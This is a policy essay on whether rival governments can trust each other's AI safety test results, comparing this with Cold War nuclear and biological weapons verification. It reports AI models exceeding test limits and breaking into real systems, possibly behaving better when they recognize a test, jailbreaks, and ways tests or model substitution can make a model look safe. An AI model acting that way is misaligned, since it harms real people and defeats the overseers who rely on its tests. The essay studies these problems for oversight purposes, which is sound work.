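If the exchange leads to risk compensation, companies whose models it covers should release them sooner after testing, or give them more dangerous abilities, than similar companies outside it. The comparison is needed because the pace was already increasing before the autumn 2026 talks between the two governments. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers had only days to study a new model, where they had once had weeks. Competition among American companies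 alone could explain that, so a further cut in testing time in 2027 would count against the exchange only if it were larger at the participating companies.

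## Whether a rival can believe the test results

The four views differ on three questions: whether an exploitative power would take part as readily as a sincere one, whether either side can believe the results it receives, and whether an exchange leads to restraint or replaces it. The second question matters whichever view is right, because the other side learns nothing about competence from a false or misleading result, which may also make a dangerous model look safe.

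Some evidence on whether a rival can believe test results comes from AI companies that have tested each other's models, outside evaluators who have read companies' private reports, and governments that have tested models from other countries.

### Four conditions for a believable result

Suppose Beijing tells Washington that China's best model tried to take over a simulated company network and failed. Washington can take comfort from this only if four things are true.

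*The model was the strongest one.* Developers often use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system called Model 2, which in mid-July was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's best-known model at the time. Someone who followed only Anthropic's releases would have missed it. A government may not know about such models either. American officials test frontier models through voluntary agreements between companies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in spring 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Washington could therefore pass on a company's results in good faith and be wrong about whether they covered the company's strongest model.

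*The testers drew out everything the model can do.* Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in only 3 of 10 attempts. A test that gave such a model one attempt would miss this ability 70% of the time, and a test with five attempts would still miss it about 17% of the time. A model whose safeguards make it refuse to attack anything will score zero, though it may be just as dangerous once someone removes them. A government that wants its model to look harmless can therefore run a short test with the safeguards on and report the score accurately.

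To trust a result, a rival must believe that the model behaved in the test as it would elsewhere. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models noticing the test. If the developer and a government laboratory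 can't agree on why the models behaved better, a rival that receives only the score has little chance of working it out.

This confusion can also make a model look worse than it is. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after their testers told them they were in a simulation. A model might be less reckless if it knew its surroundings were real, although nobody would want to rely on that.

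To believe the test results, a rival has to believe that no bad results are missing. They might be missing because a government withheld them to deceive its rival or to protect a company's secrets, or because nobody looked in the right place.

When these conditions fail, the model usually looks safer than it is, so reassuring results are worth less than alarming ones. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China's strongest model can take over the network. It also thinks that each condition has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, and that the test will expose the ability only if all four hold. The chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If China reports that the model failed, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

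0.5 × 0.59 / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5) = 0.37.

The favorable report has lowered Washington's estimate only from 50% to 37%. If each condition were 95% likely to hold, the same report would lower it to 16%.

A report that the model succeeded would be much more convincing than a report that it failed, provided Washington could see how it succeeded, because a weak model is very unlikely to complete a 32-step attack by luck. China might still exaggerate to intimidate Washington. But a shared result seems better suited to frightening both sides about the technology than to calming either.

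### What outsiders found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on withheld results comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley. Anthropic let METR read the private version of its August 2026 risk report. The company argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers never intended.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their safeguards and training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

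The private version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have reached the same overall verdict as METR and still overestimated one of the main safeguards. In an exchange between governments, Beijing would almost certainly see only the equivalent of the public version.

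The review was a fairly light check. METR worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a Chinese official has to take METR's word for both.

In a later and deeper assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private statements. In its public report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Nothing in the public wording was false, but a reader would probably have imagined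 a figure some way below two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If America had promised to slow down at that threshold, and China had agreed to slow down when America did, the two governments could have argued for months about whether the models had crossed it.

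Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is reasonable, and there would be even more reason to withhold such information from a rival state. The details that would best convince Beijing about the pace of American research may also be the ones that would help Chinese companies match it.

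Honest mistakes can also make test results misleading. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Sometimes a developer doesn't know that it has bad results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and found three break-ins. The search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found those records only when they were gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing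 else as serious.

One argument for exchanging results is that a developer preparing its records for an outsider may find problems it would otherwise have overlooked, whatever the outsider concludes from the records. This benefit doesn't depend on the outsider being friendly, although a company would presumably rather find problems during a review by METR than during one by a foreign government.

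### Companies that tested each other

In 2025, rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misalignment. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that models built to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. General chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

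The two rivals let each other look for faults in their models, and OpenAI shared in a finding that one of its own products was weak. Sceptics ask for roughly this kind of evidence, though the finding was only mildly embarrassing. Because a competitor ran the tests, OpenAI could not make its models look good by testing them lazily. The tests covered only public models, so they could not show whether either company had a stronger one in reserve.

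Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the two companies nearly did something similar in 2026. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news service summarizing a story in The Information, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. Each company could have sent prompts to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

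OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to test each other's models reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it. Their reasons are unknown, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests some plausible ones. A tester learns where its competitor's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company that releases a model after a rival has warned about it in writing may also face much larger legal claims if something goes wrong. Elon Musk, who favours such testing, made the same point about liability.

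Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because the company that goes first receives written warnings that a company staying out avoids. The 2025 tests suggest this is too strong, since both companies went ahead without anyone forcing them, though they may have more to lose now.

The failed agreement is discouraging for the United States and China. The two companies shared a country and a legal system, with courts that could punish a breach, and they were discussing only models they already sold. Governments would have no court to turn to. They have less reason to fear lawsuits, but a written warning from a rival could still embarrass them. If Beijing told Washington that an American model was unsafe and Washington allowed its release anyway, Beijing could publish the warning after the first accident. American officials who foresaw this might prefer not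 to receive the warning.

### Governments that tested together, and one that tested its rival

The nearest example of joint testing by governments comes from the international network of AI safety institutes. In its first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led the testing of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. The tests covered the model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers, and its performance in several languages. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently, since small choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, can change its score.

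The exercises suggest that institutes in different countries can agree on a procedure and compare their findings. That would be useful to the United States and China, because two honest laboratories using slightly different settings could otherwise get different results and accuse each other of cheating.

But the network's members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, are not rivals. None of them had much reason to suspect that a partner would falsify a score or hide a flaw. Everyone also had the weights, so nobody had to trust a partner's claim about which model it was testing. The exercises therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether joint testing is technically possible, but almost none about whether it would work between countries that suspect each other.

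Allies also tell each other what they find. The British institute began a cyber test on 25 July 2026 and noticed that some models had gone beyond its limits. On 3 August it informed OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in 2 of the 19 events. A tester from a rival state that found a serious weakness in an American model might be tempted to keep it secret for later use. An exchange would have to require both sides to report such findings, and each side could not easily tell whether the other was complying.

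The United States has tested its rival's models without any exchange. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had run on its own servers using the published weights. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a more recent evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, found that it refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

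Published weights make three of the four conditions much easier to meet. The Americans chose how hard to push the model, could look for signs that it behaved differently when tested, and did not depend on China to report bad results. Chinese scientists who doubted the figures could repeat the tests on the same weights. In this respect, a published model gives a rival better evidence than most exchanges do.

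The remaining condition is harder to meet, because a Chinese company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, American testers would lose most of what they can now see.

These evaluations also show what happens when a rival checks results without being asked. The American commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek findings as evidence that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Those findings and China's allegation of a backdoor in Claude might all be accurate, but each government has an interest in criticizing the other's products and will expect the other to do the same. An agreed procedure might make such findings easier to accept. It would work best if the two sides settled it before either knew whose models would do worse.

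### Checking a result without learning the secrets

Rivals could make results easier to believe by agreeing on the tests in advance, repeating each other's tests, and proving which model they had tested. All three are possible today for models with published weights, but none is fully ready for secret models, which matter more.

The simplest step is to agree on a set of tests. If two governments decide beforehand which tests to run, with what budget and how many attempts, and promise to report every result, a missing result will be obvious. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason. The Carnegie Endowment compares baseline standards for AI to the crash tests cars undergo before sale.

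Washington could keep its test questions secret until the day of the test, so that Chinese developers couldn't train their models on them. Beforehand, it would publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. Beijing could later check the questions against the code to confirm that Washington hadn't swapped in harder ones after seeing how the Chinese model performed. The questions could be used only once.

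Fingerprints of this kind are old and reliable technology, so governments could use them at once for harmless subjects, but probably not for sensitive ones. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that President Trump's June order indicated some benchmarks in the new American testing framework would remain confidential. Washington is unlikely to send Beijing tests that it withholds from its own public.

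*Having the rival rerun the tests* is the most direct check. For published models, this takes no new technology and hardly any cooperation. For a closed model, the owner could keep the weights private and let the rival's testers send it prompts, as OpenAI and Anthropic planned to do. The software for this exists, but such access would be very difficult politically, because a testing session would produce many outputs of the kind that American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of using to copy models.

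Testers who rerun an evaluation also need proof of which model is answering. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out that cloud customers have no guarantee that a response came from the model they intended to use. A government could connect its rival's testers to a weaker or better-behaved model than the one they asked for. Studying the model's responses alone is a poor way to detect the substitution, particularly if the model's owner takes care to hide it.

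In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would solve this. It proves mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the secret numbers they used. A developer would publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, then prove that a model with that fingerprint produced each answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to a complete language model.

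The main obstacle is speed. In August 2026, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* collected published figures, including one of 150 seconds per token on a single processor core for a model far smaller than any frontier model. At that rate, proving one full attempt at the British institute's simulated attack, which uses 100 million tokens, would take about 475 years on one core, or 17 days on 10,000 cores if the work divided perfectly. A frontier model would take much longer. Progress may be quick, and a start-up called Attestable announced in August that it had made such proofs practical. But a test with a few hundred short questions is a more realistic start than a long cyberattack.

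Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees or require more openness. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it answers, which can show whether someone has changed the model or the prompt. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, has the provider commit to its calculations as it runs the model and lets an auditor check them afterwards. CommitLLM is designed for models with published weights, and the checker in TOPLOC also normally needs a copy of the model. These methods could help a government confirm that a cloud company was running a particular open Chinese model, but they would be much less help with a secret one.

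Auditing a random sample reduces the work that any of these methods requires. Suppose China commits to its model's answers to 200 questions and has falsified 20 of them. If the United States picks 20 answers at random and demands proof for only those, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one fake. China would have to weigh a slightly better score against the risk of public humiliation.

Another option is to use special chips that keep a program and its data sealed while it runs, and sign a record of what they ran. Companies already sell such chips, and this method is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. But the checker has to trust whoever designed the chip, and a government that suspects American software of containing backdoors will probably suspect American chips too.

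Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model gave a particular answer, not that the developer had no stronger model elsewhere. To check that, a rival would need methods for verifying how much computing power a country uses, which are still immature. The alternative is for the developer to let outsiders in. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

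Neither Washington nor Beijing would grant that access to the other's officials, but they might conceivably grant it to an outsider whom both accepted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Four competitors were therefore willing to show a common evaluator things they would not have shown one another. An American non-profit could hardly play that role for China, and it isn't obvious who could. A team from Singapore, say, would need the technical skill to detect a hidden model, the trust of both countries' intelligence services, and permission from both governments to publish unfavorable findings.

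## What happened when rivals shared tests and data before

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about nuclear tests, but a few times they helped each other measure them. Those episodes, and two others involving biological weapons and locks for nuclear warheads, are the closest historical evidence on whether sharing tests leads rivals to restrain themselves.

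The comparison with AI is imperfect because an AI safety test checks for danger in a system that has already been built, whereas a nuclear test is part of building the weapon. Stopping nuclear tests is therefore more like pausing AI development than like exchanging safety test methods.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. Russia Matters reports that the Soviet Union also paused its tests, without formally announcing it. In about six weeks, negotiators finished a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and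 under water, but not underground. Bunn's article for the Belfer Center says both sides also reduced their production of nuclear material for weapons, their defence budgets and their troops in Central Europe.

In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw these events as something close to graduated reciprocation, until the process stalled in the autumn. Etzioni thought Western hopes were rising faster than the Kennedy administration liked, West Germany was objecting, and the approaching election discouraged further concessions. Moscow had also begun to offer steps of its own, so Washington had to match moves it had not chosen or spoil the new mood. In his account, the thaw ended because the next steps would have required more than Washington wanted to give, not because somebody cheated.

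It is less clear that Kennedy was following a strategy. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had only recently heard of Osgood's strategy, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand, so the first step was less risky than it looked.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was easy to check because fallout drifts across borders, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside. The United States also gave up little by signing it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty would prolong American superiority by limiting the Soviets to underground tests, where the United States had more experience.

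The journalist I. F. Stone used that testimony in a scathing article for The New York Review of Books in May 1970. He argued that the campaign against testing had succeeded because parents feared radioactive strontium in their children's milk. Once the atmospheric tests stopped, public support for disarmament quickly faded. The American military's conditions for backing the treaty had included a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests. McNamara testified at the same hearings that the United States would increase its missiles from more than 500 to over 1,700 by 1966. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, expected the treaty to raise the military budget.

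Stone also counted the tests. The Atomic Energy Commission told him that the United States had carried out 98 before the treaty and 210 in the seven years since. The first number is far too low. The Arms Control Association's later tally, which includes tests that were secret at the time, gives these approximate figures:

| | Tests up to the end of 1962 | Average per year, 1961–62 | Tests in 1964–69 | Average per year, 1964–69 |
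|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 53 | 275 | 46 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 69 | 94 | 16 |

Stone was right that American testing continued at a high rate. The United States had averaged about 17 tests a year from 1945 to 1962, and its later rate was nearly three times as high. But both countries had tested intensively in 1961 and 1962, after an earlier pause broke down, and both tested less once the treaty was in force, with the Soviet rate falling by about three quarters. Whether testing "increased" after the treaty therefore depends on which earlier years are used for comparison.

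The figures also don't show that the treaty caused the arms build-up. Stone himself notes that the Kennedy administration had set its goal of 1,700 missiles in 1961. His case is stronger on the underground tests, because the military obtained a public commitment to them in return for supporting the treaty. Those tests helped perfect missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets.

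### American seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1985–87

In the summer of 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended all Soviet nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. President Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The Soviet Union's 19-month pause was a bigger sacrifice than any gesture in 1963, but a smaller one than its length suggests. In *The Politics of Verification*, Van der Vink and Paine (1993) count 61 Soviet underground explosions and 62 American ones from 1984 to 1987. The Soviet Union therefore carried out about as many explosions in its 29 months of testing as the United States did in all 48.

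American officials had long argued that they could not verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes how a private group set out to show that they could. Thomas Cochran, one of the group's leaders, was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organization. Cochran and his co-authors later recalled that in October 1985 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that foreigners could place seismometers around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This was a major change for a government that had always kept such places secret.

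The council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement in May 1986. The Americans raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station was working by 9 July, six weeks after the signing. By the end of August, American and Soviet scientists were running three stations together, each roughly 200 kilometres from the test site.

Soviet leaders wanted the publicity as well as the science. On the day the first station opened, the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986) gave the project the Communist Party's official support and told the propaganda department to promote it with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. An American scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives beyond science but thought the experiments could still be valuable, which seems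 right because a government's wish for publicity doesn't change the seismic data.

By December the Soviet leadership was preparing to test again. A secret draft, *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), ordered a press campaign about the end of the moratorium and asked for proposals within a week for tests in 1987. Once testing resumed, a military official flew to each station a few days before each test to shut down and seal the instruments. The scientists had trouble getting back to restart them, so the stations were down about half the time.

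Cochran argued that this did not ruin the project, because its main purpose was to find out whether such stations could detect a *secret* test. The Soviet government was now formally notifying the Americans of its tests, which it had never announced before. The stations could still record earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada, which helped scientists learn how well the local rock carried seismic waves. One research team had calculated that 25 such stations inside the Soviet Union, and some outside, could verify a ban on explosions above one kiloton.

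On 1 August 1986, during the moratorium, instruments recorded a tremor near a Soviet test site in the Arctic, in an area that rarely has earthquakes. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that readings from nearby stations could not settle whether it was a bomb, but that more distant ones later showed it was an earthquake. Without good measurements, the earthquake could have been mistaken for a test that broke the moratorium.

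The American government was less welcoming than the Soviet one. When Cochran's group invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites in Nevada, Washington would let them visit the sites only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring equipment. Moscow refused to let them take part. The seismologists therefore had seven days in the United States, and chose the sites while in California, using slides, rock samples and maps.

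### Measuring each other's bombs in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union soon held an official exchange about the equipment that Washington wanted to demonstrate. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They had observed the limit since 1976, but the United States had not ratified the treaty and, from 1981, repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

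The accusation rested largely on a mistake about rock. Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction,

where *M* is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants from past tests. The American constants came mainly from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Kazakhstan's cooler rock carries them better, so the same bomb looks bigger there. American scientists had seen this problem at home. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons.

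In 1977, a panel of government advisers agreed that estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. As a result, legal Soviet tests near the limit looked like violations.

Officials also misused the remaining uncertainty. They put the accuracy of seismic estimates at a factor of two, so estimates for a 150-kiloton test would usually fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviets could therefore set off 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or below, and was just as likely to be estimated at more than 600, so a cheat could not count on a low estimate. Scientists could also have reduced the error from a factor of two to about 1.5 by combining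 three independent measurements from different kinds of seismic wave.

Reagan wanted another method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock wave, and so the size of the explosion.

To settle the argument, the two governments agreed to let each side measure one of the other's explosions. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from the rival weapons laboratories proposed comparing the methods directly after coming to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

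The Nevada result embarrassed the American hosts. CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismometers measured 140. American officials insisted that the test had complied with the treaty. They were probably right, since CORRTEX had an error of about 30%, but they had made less allowance for error in measurements of Soviet tests. In a September statement, the White House still declared that the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

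The treaty finally took effect in December 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both credit the experiment with making that possible. The claim is plausible because the two governments had disagreed about how to measure explosions, and the experiment gave them a shared procedure and data to argue over.

Van der Vink and Paine accept that the talks improved verification and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but they think the dispute over measurement was mostly a diversion. The Reagan and Bush administrations didn't want a complete test ban, and CORRTEX suited them because it can't find secret tests, since it works only when someone has drilled a hole beside the bomb beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw this as a virtue, because working on the method took time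 away from working on a ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that they hoped an appearance of progress would weaken the campaign for a ban.

This is the best historical support for the view that technical cooperation can legitimize a race. The officials were open about what they were doing, and the treaty they promoted restrained very little. Negotiators probably chose the 150-kiloton limit partly because it hardly affected American weapons. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States set off about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

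### Declarations that hid a weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. To reduce suspicion, its members agreed in September 1986 to a set of confidence-building measures. They would declare their highest-security laboratories, report unusual outbreaks of disease, and encourage their scientists to publish and to meet one another. Members made the first declarations in 1987, and filling in the forms took almost no effort.

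The Soviet Union took part while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Since the early 1970s, a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat had been helping the military turn diseases such as plague and smallpox into weapons. Soviet officials could declare a laboratory, and even describe its safety equipment accurately, without admitting what it was for.

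Reports of outbreaks were no more reliable. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. At the 1986 conference, Soviet delegates still blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

The declarations exposed none of this. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British specialists visited four of its sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted that the programme had existed. Russia's declaration that year, made after the leaders had changed policy, was somewhat more truthful. It acknowledged past offensive work, though not all of it.

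### Locks for a rival's warheads

A country can also want its enemy's weapons to be safer. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so Washington had good reason to want similar locks on Soviet weapons. American officials described the idea publicly and encouraged the Soviets to adopt it.

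Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States has shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and not others. He argues that a strong interest in preventing accidents is not enough, because sharing also depends heavily on how complicated the technology is. A government can describe the idea of a simple lock in a speech and leave its rival's engineers to build one. More advanced systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers pick up by working together. That work can expose weapon designs, so it usually requires scientists who already know and trust each other.

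After the Cold War, American and Russian laboratories had such relationships, partly because some of their scientists had met during the 1988 experiment. They worked together through the 1990s to secure Russian nuclear material. China had fewer of these contacts. When Chinese scientists asked for help with locks for nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared they would learn too much about American weapons.

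Recipients of safety technology can be suspicious too. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its nuclear weapons, but not the locks themselves. Pakistani officials reportedly worried that American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden switch for disabling them, much as Chinese officials now worry about backdoors in American AI.

Ding's argument is awkward for optimists because the most valuable technical exchanges need professional trust before they begin, and the easiest way to build that trust is through earlier exchanges. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the Soviet case that contact between specialists now may make cooperation possible later. It suggests discussing protocols for managing risk or reporting incidents instead of technical matters, to avoid making Chinese AI more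 capable.

Cooperation between scientists has also depended on politics. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that American and Chinese nuclear scientists began working together after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was eager to learn, and the Americans were eager to resume contacts that the 1949 revolution had cut off.

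Politics could also end the cooperation. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped in the late 1990s amid American accusations of Chinese spying. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organization that works on nuclear threats. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

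### Did exchange cause trust?

| Case | What the rivals exchanged | Main cost | Could the other side check? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963 | Matching pauses in atmospheric tests, then a treaty | Low, because underground tests continued | Yes, from outside | A short thaw and continued underground testing |
| Moratorium and seismic stations, 1985–87 | Access for foreign instruments, and their data | 19 months without Soviet tests | Yes, though the stations closed during later tests | Soviet testing resumed, but monitoring expanded |
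| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Measurements of one explosion on each side | Some loss of secrecy | Yes, on site | Ratification of a limit that both already observed |
| Biological declarations, from 1986 | Forms about laboratories and outbreaks | Almost nothing | Hardly at all | The Soviet programme continued |
| Nuclear safety and security technology, from the 1960s | The idea of locks, and later practical help | The risk of exposing weapon designs | Only partly | Better protection, but no halt to the arms race |

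In each of the first three cases, some kind of restraint accompanied or followed the exchange, but at least one leader had changed course first. In July 1963, before the treaty talks opened, Khrushchev dropped his five-year insistence on banning underground tests too. He was quarrelling openly with China and wanted to spend less on weapons. Gorbachev suspended testing before any American seismometer arrived. The two governments agreed to design their joint experiment at the December 1987 summit where their leaders signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles.

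If leaders who already want restraint are also more willing to share data, sharing will seem to cause restraint even if it has no effect. Suppose that half of all leaders have decided to ease a rivalry. Of these, 80% permit an exchange and 60% go on to hold back, whether or not there was an exchange. Of the other leaders, only 20% permit an exchange and 10% hold back. Among governments that exchange data, the share that holds back is then

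0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%.

Among those that don't, it is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%.

Restraint is two and a half times as common after an exchange, although in this invented example the exchange did nothing.

Comparing the American and Soviet governments after 1988 helps to separate the possibilities, because both had taken part in the same experiment and had the chance to learn the same things. In Kazakhstan, a popular movement against nuclear testing grew after two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, and the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. The United States carried out more than a dozen tests after that, until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992. The difference probably had more to do with domestic politics than with anything scientists had learned at the test sites.

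The other comparison, between two Soviet decisions in 1986, shows that good conduct in an exchange about one technology is weak evidence of good conduct in another. In July, the Soviet leadership supported placing American seismometers near its main nuclear test site. In September, Soviet diplomats agreed to exchange biological data while Soviet scientists were making germ weapons. An American who took the seismometers as proof that the Soviet Union was sincere would have been badly wrong about biology.

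Still, the exchanges probably had some effect. In its annual report on Soviet compliance in February 1990, the American government stopped alleging "likely" violations of the testing limit and said only that past evidence had suggested some. By then, Americans had measured a Soviet test on site, and a Soviet journal had published the yields of many earlier ones. Readings from a station in Norway matched the published yields to within 30% for the four explosions that outsiders could compare. The better data made the old accusation harder to defend, though the fall of the Berlin Wall had also given Americans reason to think more kindly of Moscow.

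The exchanges also left behind equipment and experience. By 1993, a joint programme that grew out of this cooperation was running seismic stations across the former Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States sent data the other way. When governments became interested in a complete test ban, they had less reason to call it technically impossible. Shared testing may matter most after leaders have decided to limit themselves, when a lack of reliable checks could still keep them from doing so.

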